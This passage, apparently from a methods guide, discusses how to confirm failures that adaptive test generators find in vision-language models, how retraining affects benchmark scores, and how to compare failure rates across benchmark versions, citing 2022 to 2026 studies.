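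The tester first needs to reword the question, because "above it" could refer to the train or the light. The tester can then find the cause of the failure by asking about each step separately, beginning with how many traffic lights are to the left of the train. If the target answers each part correctly but still repeatedly fails the whole question, it has trouble combining the steps.

### A checking procedure

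The checks below start with repeat sampling, which needs only a few queries. Blind human answers come next because varying an item is pointless if it has no correct answer.

| Check | Result that weakens the case for a gap | Result that strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat sampling | Most new answers are right: chance | Most new answers are wrong |
| 2. Blind human answers | People disagree, can't answer or contradict the reference: faulty item | People independently give the reference answer |
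| 3. Rewording | The target succeeds with most other wordings: sensitivity to phrasing | The error survives several wordings |
| 4. Minimal image pairs | The target answers correctly when only the relevant fact changes: something specific to the original | The target misses the change |
| 5. Removal of the image | The target gives the right answer without it: the text gives the answer away | The answer is wrong only with the image (misreading), or the same wrong answer appears without it (guessing) |
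| 6. Higher resolution | The target succeeds: the detail was too small | The error remains |
| 7. New images | The target mostly succeeds: the failure belongs to one picture | The target often fails on valid items |

For the second check, several people should answer the question from the image without seeing the reference answer or the target's reply. This can remove a large share of the questions in a generated test. A researcher on Qi and Wang's project tried to label 372 pairs of questions about whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. For 153 pairs, the researcher could not answer one or both questions from the image.

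Models can do a first pass at separating real errors from faulty test items. Qi and Wang had three models answer each question without seeing the stored answer, and kept a pair only if the majority agreed with it. Of the 100 failures they had audited by hand, this filter kept 30 of the 45 real errors, one of the 37 wrong labels and four of the 18 ambiguous cases. It may do worse on other pairs, since they had used the same 100 to tune it. It also discards a third of the real errors, probably including some that the judging models also make.

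People are still needed for the final decision. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to find wrong labels in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The models agreed in rejecting only one of the 14 labels that a human annotator had identified as wrong. But untrained people are not reliable judges either. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* found that a language model alone did better than crowd workers without substantial training, and that people working with a model did better than either.

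If there are too many failures to check by hand, people can start with the questions to which several models give the same wrong answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) found 134 such questions among the 1,500 in MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark. The paper treats these only as possibly mislabeled. When two of the three models were both wrong, the two chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, so agreement among models could also mean a shared error.

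Rewording a test item can introduce new faults. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, most annotators rejected 39 of the automatically rephrased question templates because the meaning had shifted or become unclear. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a less visible problem. If new wording makes the target answer in longer sentences, a program that searches for a fixed pattern may miss the answer and record a failure. People should approve the new wordings, and the grader should read full sentences.

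Qi and Wang rephrased the questions their model had failed. Under the same instruction, the model got both answers right in 25% of the pairs with the new wording, compared with 10% with the original. Part of the difference comes from the counting questions, where the rephrasing also replaced the false number with another.

A minimal image pair is two pictures that differ only in the fact the question asks about, such as whether a tree holds six birds or seven. Edited pictures need the checks described in the section on images, and pairs of natural photographs need checking too. Guo reports that NaturalBench, a benchmark of paired photographs, discarded about 40% of its candidate pairs because one caption fitted both photographs.

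### Questions that models can answer without the picture

Many benchmark questions fail the image-removal check. Yuan and colleagues gave five models only the text of the questions. The models answered 66.7% of those in AI2D, the set of school science diagrams, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) shows that a model can also learn shortcuts from a test's wording. A model that saw no images gained 17.9 points on VSI-Bench after training on the text of other questions from the same test.

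Failures collected from a single target have textual patterns too. Qi and Wang trained simple classifiers on the text of one set of failed pairs, and the classifiers got both answers right in 73.2% of the failed pairs they had not seen. Only questions about a count of one were singular, so answering "yes" to singular questions and "no" to plural ones solved 78.7% of the counting pairs. A model retrained on such failures can appear fixed without getting better at reading images.

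These shortcuts are avoidable. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* controls how its questions are phrased, and six open models lost 34 to 61 points on its plainest questions when the image was missing.

The check also needs an estimate of what chance would produce. MMStar's builders had removed questions that models could answer without images. On 20.2% of the benchmark's questions, the three models that Degtiarev and colleagues tested were exactly as accurate on average without the image as with it. When the researchers shuffled the image-free results among the questions, they still got a match on 17.0%, so only about 3 points need another explanation. On more than half of the 303 matching questions, all three models were wrong both with and without the image. All three were correct without the image on only 26 of them.

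Some models decline to answer when the image is missing, which complicates the comparison. Without the image, GPT-5 Nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions, compared with 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. The tester should record such replies as missing rather than wrong.

### Resolution and new images

To check resolution, the tester can enlarge the relevant part of the picture or use a version of the target that accepts more pixels. In Liu and colleagues' tables, PaliGemma2-3B scored higher at 448 pixels per side than at 224, by 1.9 points on questions about everyday photographs, 1.3 on diagrams and 2.9 on locating objects. These average gains are small, but a failure that depends on one tiny object could still disappear at the higher resolution.

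Testing a model on new images shows how far a weakness extends. On pairs labelled by a person, Qi and Wang's model answered 91.8% of left/right questions correctly but only 42.9% of above/below questions. The researchers then tested it on controlled photographs of two objects. When the questions used the words "below" and "above", it was right on 96.1% of the photographs with one object under another. The model can evidently interpret these words and recognise the arrangement, so the weakness may be confined to more complicated scenes.

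A tester also has to decide how many failures on new images are enough to indicate a real gap. If a target normally fails 10% of valid questions, it will fail six or more of 20 new ones by chance about 1% of the time. Six failures are therefore good evidence when the tester is checking a single suspected weakness. But if the tester checks 100, about one would reach six failures by chance even if none were real, so the tester should retest any that do on another 20 images.

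### Yes/no questions and counts above five

Xu and colleagues describe four recurring patterns in the failures that FuzzingRL found. The target changes its answer when the point of reference changes from "you" to "the camera", says "yes" too often, makes mistakes when a question adds a condition, and miscounts when there are more than five objects. Xu and colleagues illustrate the patterns with examples but don't report a failure rate for any of them. In their table, people score 100% on the generated questions. But people also decided which replies were correct, so this score isn't an independent check of the items.

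To check for a bias towards "yes" or "no", the tester needs equal numbers of questions with each correct answer. If a target overuses "yes", a generator rewarded for failures will learn to write questions whose answer is "no". Every mistake will then be a wrong "yes", even when the target has misread the picture. For a red apple, the tester can ask both "Is the apple red?" and "Is the apple green?" A target that often says "yes" to both has a bias, while one that gives wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers equally often probably has trouble with colour.

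Wrong labels could also make a target look biased. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked the labels in POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% were mislabelled and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labelled "no". A wrong "no" label makes a correct "yes" look like bias, while a wrong "yes" label counts a false "yes" as correct. Label errors in POPE are therefore more likely to hide a bias towards "yes" than to create one.

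Xu and colleagues suggest that the target's bias toward saying "yes" can outweigh what it sees. Qi and Wang's work shows how to test this. Their retrained model agreed that one object was "on" another in 70.3% of the photographs where it was actually underneath, up from 11.7% before retraining. When the model had to choose between four captions, it picked the right one for every one of these photographs. The same comparison could show whether Xu and colleagues' target misjudges the picture or only answers yes/no questions badly. Without it, the tendency to say "yes" is believable but poor evidence of a gap in perception.

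The reference answer needs particular care when the count is above five. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found wrong numbers in about 40% of the counting answers in one model-generated set. Wrong references are less of a concern in FuzzingRL, where people judged the final answers, but people can also disagree about a flock of partly hidden birds, so at least two should count independently. The tester should also record how far off the target was, because if there are twelve birds, exact grading treats an answer of eleven as just as wrong as an answer of two.

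Pictures with more than five objects tend to show them smaller and closer together, so a target that miscounts them may have difficulty with crowding rather than number. To tell which, the tester can render scenes with three to ten objects of the same size and spacing, and then enlarge real photographs on which the target failed. Edited photographs are less suitable because image editors often get counts wrong. The tester can also remove the image to see whether the target is guessing a typical number.

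A high score on counting questions can be just as hard to interpret. Qi and Wang's original model got 98% of the independently labelled counting pairs right, but a classifier that read only the questions got 94%. The drop that Xu and colleagues saw for counts above five is probably a real failure, but they give no figures that show its cause.

### Does retraining confirm the failures?

If the failures are real, training the target on corrected versions of the failed items should also improve it on other tests. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma3-4B this way on items that AuditDM had generated. As a control, they trained another copy on the same images with questions written by the untrained Gemma3-4B.

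| Benchmark | Original model | Same images, without AuditDM | With AuditDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 67.6 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
| MMTBench | 53.2 | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| Seed-Bench | 65.7 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| MMMU | 39.6 | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| MMStar | 46.1 | 45.6 | 52.4 |
| RealWorldQA | 54.5 | 56.3 | 61.4 |
| POPE | 85.1 | 84.2 | 85.5 |

The paper's introduction gives the MMBench result as 73.8, but its tables list 75.0 for this model and 73.8 for the larger Gemma3-12B. The control shows that extra training on these images accounts for only 2 of the 7.4 points gained on MMBench.

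The answers in the training data may explain much of the rest. AuditDM takes them from its reference models. A small model usually improves when it learns from stronger models' answers (distillation), even if the questions don't target its weaknesses. Liu and colleagues don't state where the control's answers came from. If Gemma3-4B answered its own questions, the control didn't have a stronger model to learn from.

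The breadth of the gains fits this explanation. MMMU, which depends heavily on expert knowledge, rose by 5.6 points, and the retrained model overtook Gemma3-12B on five of the paper's eight benchmarks. Targeted repair could also produce broad gains if the failures were varied enough. Separating the two causes would require the same reference models to answer an equal number of questions from the untrained generator about the same images. Liu and colleagues report no such experiment.

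Qi and Wang trained one copy of their model on verified failures and another on verified pairs chosen without regard to failure. On new pairs labelled by a person, the two copies scored 92.4% and 92.0%, up from 87.4% for the original. The copy trained on failures corrected more of the other failed pairs, 82.8% against 73.4%, but was barely more accurate than the second copy on the new pairs. This makes it less likely that AuditDM's broad gains depended on finding the target's weaknesses, although the two projects used different models and kinds of questions.

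Part of a gain on MMBench can also come from scoring. Qi and Wang's retrained model gained 6.5 points under the official scoring program, which could not parse 7.4% of the original model's replies and 1.2% of the retrained model's. With a more lenient parser, the score was 85.6% before retraining and 85.3% after. Liu and colleagues rewrote their matching program and evaluated every model the same way, so the problem may be smaller in their results.

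Retraining on faulty failures can also raise a benchmark score. When Qi and Wang trained on failures without verifying them, the official MMBench score rose from 77.6% to 83.6%, but accuracy on the independently labelled pairs fell from 87.4% to 80.8%. Accuracy fell most on negated statements about absent objects, from 88.0% to 4.0%, and none of the five benchmarks they had used during development revealed the damage.

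Retraining is more convincing evidence when the tester measures the suspected skill on new items with independent labels. After retraining, Qi and Wang's model rose from 66.7% to 96.8% on spatial relations, and by almost as much on the pairs whose wording pointed to the wrong answer. This is good evidence that the weakness was real and that training can repair it, at least for the kind of photographs and questions they used.

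## Comparing scores when the test keeps changing

After repairing a model, a team usually runs the search again and compares the new failure rate with the old one. The two rates are measured on different questions, and the generator, the search budget or the verifier may also have changed.

### Searched failure rates and ordinary ones

Suppose 2% of users' questions require counting more than five objects. The target fails 40% of these and 3% of all other questions, so users get a wrong answer about 3.7% of the time. If an adaptive generator finds this weakness and 60% of the questions it writes require counting more than five objects, the same model's measured failure rate is about 25%.

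A tester can try to correct for this by weighting each skill by how often users need it. This recovers the 3.7% here, but only because the example assumes that the generator's counting questions are no harder than the users' questions. Real generators also search for the hardest questions within each skill. Jain and colleagues averaged failure rates across skills with equal weights, and the average rose from 33.4% with the untrained generator to 48.3% with the trained one. The overall rate rose by about as much, so the trained generator did more than shift toward the target's weak skills. To estimate how often users meet a failure, a tester needs a random sample of users' questions.

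The failure rate may therefore rise between two versions of a test because the target became worse, the generator improved, or the search budget grew. In Jain and colleagues' main comparison, the target stayed the same and the choice of generator alone moved the rate from 32.2% to 50.7%. A larger search budget matters most when the tester reports the share of images with at least one failure found. If each query has a 1% chance of exposing a failure, ten queries per image will find failures on 9.6% of the images, and 100 queries will find them on 63%.

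### Measures that state the effort

One remedy is to report valid failures per 1,000 queries to the target. Reinforcement learning raised this rate from 270 to 397 for Jain and colleagues' generator, but these figures leave out the queries made during training. Suppose training took 20,000 queries and the trained generator then wrote 1,000 questions. If the tester discarded the failures found in training, the total is 397 failures in 21,000 queries, or about 19 per 1,000. If the system kept those failures and people can still check them, the rate should be between 270 and 397. A fair comparison with a prompted generator has to count both the training queries and the failures they exposed.

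Against a strong target, a more natural measure is the number of queries to the first confirmed failure, one that has survived repeat sampling and a human check. This number varies widely by chance. If 1% of queries lead to a confirmed failure, the average wait is 100 queries, but half the searches will succeed by the 69th query and one in ten will need more than 229, so a tester should run several independent searches and report the median. If 1,000 queries produce no confirmed failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3% (three divided by the number of queries), though only for the kind of question that this generator writes.

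Neither measure shows whether the failures are all of one kind, so the tester should also report how many skills are covered by a fixed number of questions. Otherwise, a larger set will cover more skills just because of its size, since a rare skill can then reach Jain and colleagues' threshold of 20 questions. To compare a set of 10,000 questions with one of 2,000, a tester can draw 2,000 at random from the larger set, count the skills covered, and repeat the draw a few times.

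### A procedure for versions

1. Freeze and date each set. Save the images, questions, reference answers and grading rule together. If someone later corrects an answer, give the corrected set a new version number.
2. Keep a common group of items. Put the same few hundred items in every version, and don't use the answers of the models under comparison to choose them.
3. Run old and new models on old and new sets, with the same settings. Include at least one model with downloadable weights, because a provider can withdraw a commercial model before the next version is ready.
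4. Keep part of each set private.
5. Record the generator, the verifier and the budget, including exact model versions, prompts, training queries and the stopping rule. If the verifier changes, use the new one to regrade the stored replies from earlier versions.

The third step matters because a harder test doesn't lower every model's score equally. Zhang and colleagues used *KBE-DME* to add up to three reasoning steps to questions from A-OKVQA, a dataset that combines images with general knowledge. LLaVA-OV fell from first of five models, at 60.8%, to last, at 25.3%, while GPT-4o fell only from 60.1% to 36.3%. A tester who ran only one model on both sets would therefore have got a very different estimate of the added difficulty depending on which model they used.

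The advice about regrading is given for a similar reason. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) scored the same models in several ways. Gemini models did badly on a measure that judged the reply as a whole, partly because they write long answers. When the grader checked each claim in a reply separately, Gemini seemed not much more likely than GPT to make things up. Switching between these graders from one version to the next would look like a change in the models.

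### Separating a change in the model from a change in the test

In this invented example, a team builds 400 items against its old model in January and another 400 against its new model in July. It also has a common group of 400 items, chosen without using either model's answers.

| Accuracy | January set | July set | Common items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 45% | 80% |
| New model | 72% | 50% | 88% |

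The new model scores higher than the old one on all three groups of items. But if the team publishes each model's score on its own set, accuracy appears to fall from 60% to 50%.

Its lead is 12 points on the January set and 5 on the July set. Each model was the target of one of these sets. If that cost both the same number of points, averaging the two leads cancels it, as in the earlier comparison of models A and B:

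(12 + 5) / 2 = 8.5

The common items give an improvement of 8 points, which agrees well with the estimate of 8.5. The old model scored 15 points lower on the July set than on the January set, and the new model scored 22 points lower, so the July set is harder by an average of 18.5 points. The apparent fall of 10 points is the 8.5-point improvement minus the 18.5-point increase in difficulty.

The team should also check whether the 5-point lead on the July set could be chance. Both models answered the same 400 items, so only the items that exactly one model got right matter. A 5-point lead is a net gain of 20 items. If the new model gained 50 items and lost 30, chance is an unlikely explanation, but if it gained 100 and lost 80, a difference of that size would often occur by chance. The team can check this only if it stored the verdict for every item, not just the totals.

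The team still can't tell from these figures why the July set is harder. To find out, it can run the generator it froze in January against the new model with the January budget. If the January generator finds few failures while the July generator finds many, the generator improved.

### Which items to keep in common

Common items stop being useful once every model passes them. A selection rule from a system called VLSafetyBencher can help to avoid this. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, built the system to test for harmful output, but the rule works equally well for wrong answers. It scores each item by how evenly a panel of models splits on it, using the entropy

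C = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of the panel that fails. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If 5 of 10 models fail an item, p is 0.5, both terms equal 0.5, and the item carries 1 bit, the maximum. If a single model fails it, the terms are about 0.33 and 0.14, and the item carries 0.47 bits. An item that all the models fail, or none of them, carries nothing.

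Zhu and colleagues give this score half the weight in their selection and the rest to severity and variety. When they removed the whole selection step, the average distance of the models' scores from their mean fell from 15.0 points to 5.2. The selection step therefore spreads the models' scores apart, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the entropy term.

The rule also has a flaw that matters more for right and wrong answers. If ten models all guess at a yes/no question, about five will fail, and the item gets nearly the maximum score even though it doesn't measure ability. A question with a wrong reference answer can split a panel in the same way. The tester should therefore check that the models that pass an item tend to do better on the others. The panel should exclude the models being compared, because using a model to select items lowers its own score.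 Because the rule picks items that divide models, the gaps between models will be wider on these items than on ordinary questions.

### When the developer trains on the published failures

Testers often publish failures so that developers can fix them, usually by training on the published items. Those items then no longer measure what they did before. Suppose a model scores 50% on both the public and private parts of a test set. After retraining, it scores 85% on the public part and 58% on the private part, so only 8 of the 35 points gained on the public items carry over to new items of the same kind. The private part has to be large for this comparison to work. A gain of 8 points could be chance with 200 private items, but is very unlikely to be with 1,000.

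Private items also become less reliable with use. Every time a tester sends one to a commercial model, the provider receives a copy. And if the tester reports a score on the private items after each attempted fix, the developer can keep the model versions that happen to score well, without ever seeing a question.

A good score on the private items doesn't rule out damage elsewhere, because those items test the same weaknesses. Qi and Wang's model lost almost all its accuracy on one kind of negated statement after training on unverified failures, which is a reason to include a broad set of ordinary questions too. A new search against the retrained model will shift from the weaknesses the developer has fixed to others. The failure rate can therefore stay about the same through several versions while the model steadily improves.

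### Do repeated rounds keep yielding progress?

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses this cycle mathematically. In each round, developers train a model on the current data, and annotators find everything it gets wrong. The organisers then mix these errors in equal parts with the original data and the errors from each earlier round. The theory assumes that developers can always reduce the error rate on the current mixture to a small value ε, but no further.

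With ε at 1%, the first model errs on at most 1% of the original data. Those errors make up half of the second mixture, so the second model can fail at most 2% of them, and the two models are both wrong on at most 0.02% of the original data. The third mixture has three equal parts, and the third model can fail at most 3% of each, so the first and third models are both wrong on at most 0.03% of the original data. The second model may be wrong on up to 2% of the original data, so the second and third are both wrong on at most 0.06%. A majority vote fails only where at least two of the three models are wrong, so it fails on at most 0.11% of the original data. Three rounds reduce the maximum error from 1% to about a tenth of that, and in general the new maximum is proportional to ε².

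The guarantee does not cover later rounds. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the vote's error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds follow. The error persists because models can forget parts of the mixture. Once the mixture has 100 parts, each is only 1% of the data, so a model can fail one part completely and still meet the 1% target. Running the three-round procedure three times inside a larger loop reduces the error to the order of ε³ but takes nine rounds.

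These are worst cases, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated the simple design, 100 times on small photographs and 50 times on pairs of sentences. They kept only examples that an existing model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible, but the error still levelled off above zero.

Their result is worse for data with wrong labels. If more than a fraction ε of the examples have random labels, those examples come to make up a substantial part of the mixture, because every model fails many of them. Guo also found bad labels concentrated among the failures of image classifiers.

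The theory addresses whether training on failures keeps improving models. It doesn't predict that a search against a fixed target will run out of failures, because it assumes that annotators find them all. Its practical lesson is that developers should limit forgetting by giving old failures a reasonable share of the training data, and testers should check for it by continuing to run the old test sets on new models.

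### MMBench-Live: refreshing without a target

A team that mainly worries about leaked items can replace them without searching for any model's failures. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates this for MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. The system summarises what each MMBench task is meant to test and what its pictures look like. It then collects recent pictures that fit, in some cases restricting the search to the past year, and has two models write questions about them. A language model that can't see the picture checks each answer using reports from other programs, such as an object detector. The system rewrites the search terms if fewer than seven of the first ten pictures found are suitable, but it never uses the answers of the models under test.

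The result is about 5,900 new items. Each update costs about $30 and takes one to two hours. People checked a sample of the answers and found 96% correct. At that rate, roughly 230 answers in the full set are wrong.

Liu and colleagues describe the rankings as stable. The rank correlation between the old and new benchmarks is 0.83, but they tested only six models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Among six models, swapping three neighbouring pairs gives a correlation of 0.83. On individual tasks the correlation is only 0.43. The top two models on MMBench-Live are 0.06 points apart, or about four questions.

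The ranking also depended on which models built the test. When Liu and colleagues replaced the GPT models in their system with Qwen models, Qwen3-VL-8B moved from third place to first. It gained 2.0 points, while the other five models lost between 2.2 and 3.1. With 5,900 items, sampling error is about one point either way, so chance is unlikely to explain these changes. Qwen3-VL had helped to build the second version, which may have made the pictures or questions easier for models in its own family. This is a good reason to record which models generated each version.

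The evidence that refreshing reduces memorisation is also weaker than it first looks. The test compares a model's confidence in its answers to the original questions and to paraphrases of them, on the theory that it will be more confident about wording it has seen in training. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence was higher for the originals by 0.012 on MMBench and 0.006 on MMBench-Live. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B can't have memorised the MMBench-Live questions, because newer models wrote them. About half of the difference on MMBench may therefore have another cause.

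Fresh questions can also be easy. All six models scored between 74% and 83%, and one got 97% on the simplest group of tasks. Refreshing a test protects against leaks but doesn't create more room for scores to improve.

### Evidence on the strongest models of late 2026

Most of the closed-loop results so far come from targets that are small or old by current standards. Jain and colleagues' targets had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and AuditDM's had at most 28 billion. The strongest model Xu and colleagues tested was probably GPT-4o, from 2024.

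Developers do use such loops on newer models. For *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a small model that runs on users' own devices, the developers used Qwen3.6-27B to search for failures and revise a catalogue of weaknesses after every round. Over time, the loop replaced all the weaknesses in the catalogue that the developers had initially suspected and found kinds they had not listed, including needless refusals and nonsensical arithmetic. But VisionPsy-Nano was much weaker than Qwen3.6-27B.

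Zhou and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.2 and report that leading models do significantly worse under adaptive testing. Their system adds irrelevant text, false appeals to authority or cluttered backgrounds to existing items, and chooses the most effective changes using results on a fifth of the items. The average prompt length grew from 122 to 2,042, so much of the drop may come from long distracting text rather than poor vision. Grading was automatic, and no one checked that the altered items were still valid.

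The best evidence on newer models comes from *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its system uses GPT-6.1-Sol to turn existing datasets into new benchmarks of 200 items each. For the seven benchmarks that use only images and text, the system then tested Qwen3.8-27B for one or two rounds. In each round, GPT-6.1-Sol analyzed the model's wrong answers, discarded those with doubtful reference answers, and wrote instructions for building harder items. People checked every reference answer with help from GPT-6.1-Sol and found 96% to 99% of each benchmark's items correct.

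| Model | Lowest and highest score | Failures in 1,400 items | Valid failures per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (source of the feedback) | 57.5–68.0% | 507 | 338–362 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 84.0–98.5% | 114 | 61–81 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 91.5–98.5% | 65 | 26–46 |

The last column is a range because Xiong and colleagues don't report which models failed the 34 faulty items. The lower figure is correct if the model failed as many of them as it could have, and the upper figure is correct if it failed none.

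Even by the lower figure, GPT-6.1-Sol failed at least 36 valid items. At least 14 of them were in the benchmark on artworks, where a wrong answer may come from gaps in the model's knowledge of art history. At least nine more were in a benchmark on whether a picture contains enough evidence to answer a question, such as whether another package stands behind a carton. On geography and animals, faulty items could account for all of its failures. Since GPT-6.1-Sol wrote the items and helped to check them, its scores may be too high and the count of faulty items too low.

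The results for Qwen3.8-27B show that a search can end with many valid failures in a recent open model. Xiong and colleagues give no scores from before the first round, so the results don't show how many of those failures the feedback produced. In a separate comparison on three benchmarks, adding a round of feedback barely changed two model judges' validity ratings for the answers, except for a small drop on one benchmark.

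The evidence for the strongest models is indirect. GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash failed valid items that a loop had developed from another model's mistakes, and the study tested no Claude model. None of these studies ran a closed loop for several rounds directly against one of the strongest models and had people confirm the failures, so it is unproven that such a loop would keep finding valid failures. The experiment would be affordable, because at GPT-6.1-Sol's failure rate on these items, collecting 100 valid failures would take about 2,200 to 3,900 queries, even if feedback from its own mistakes didn't help.
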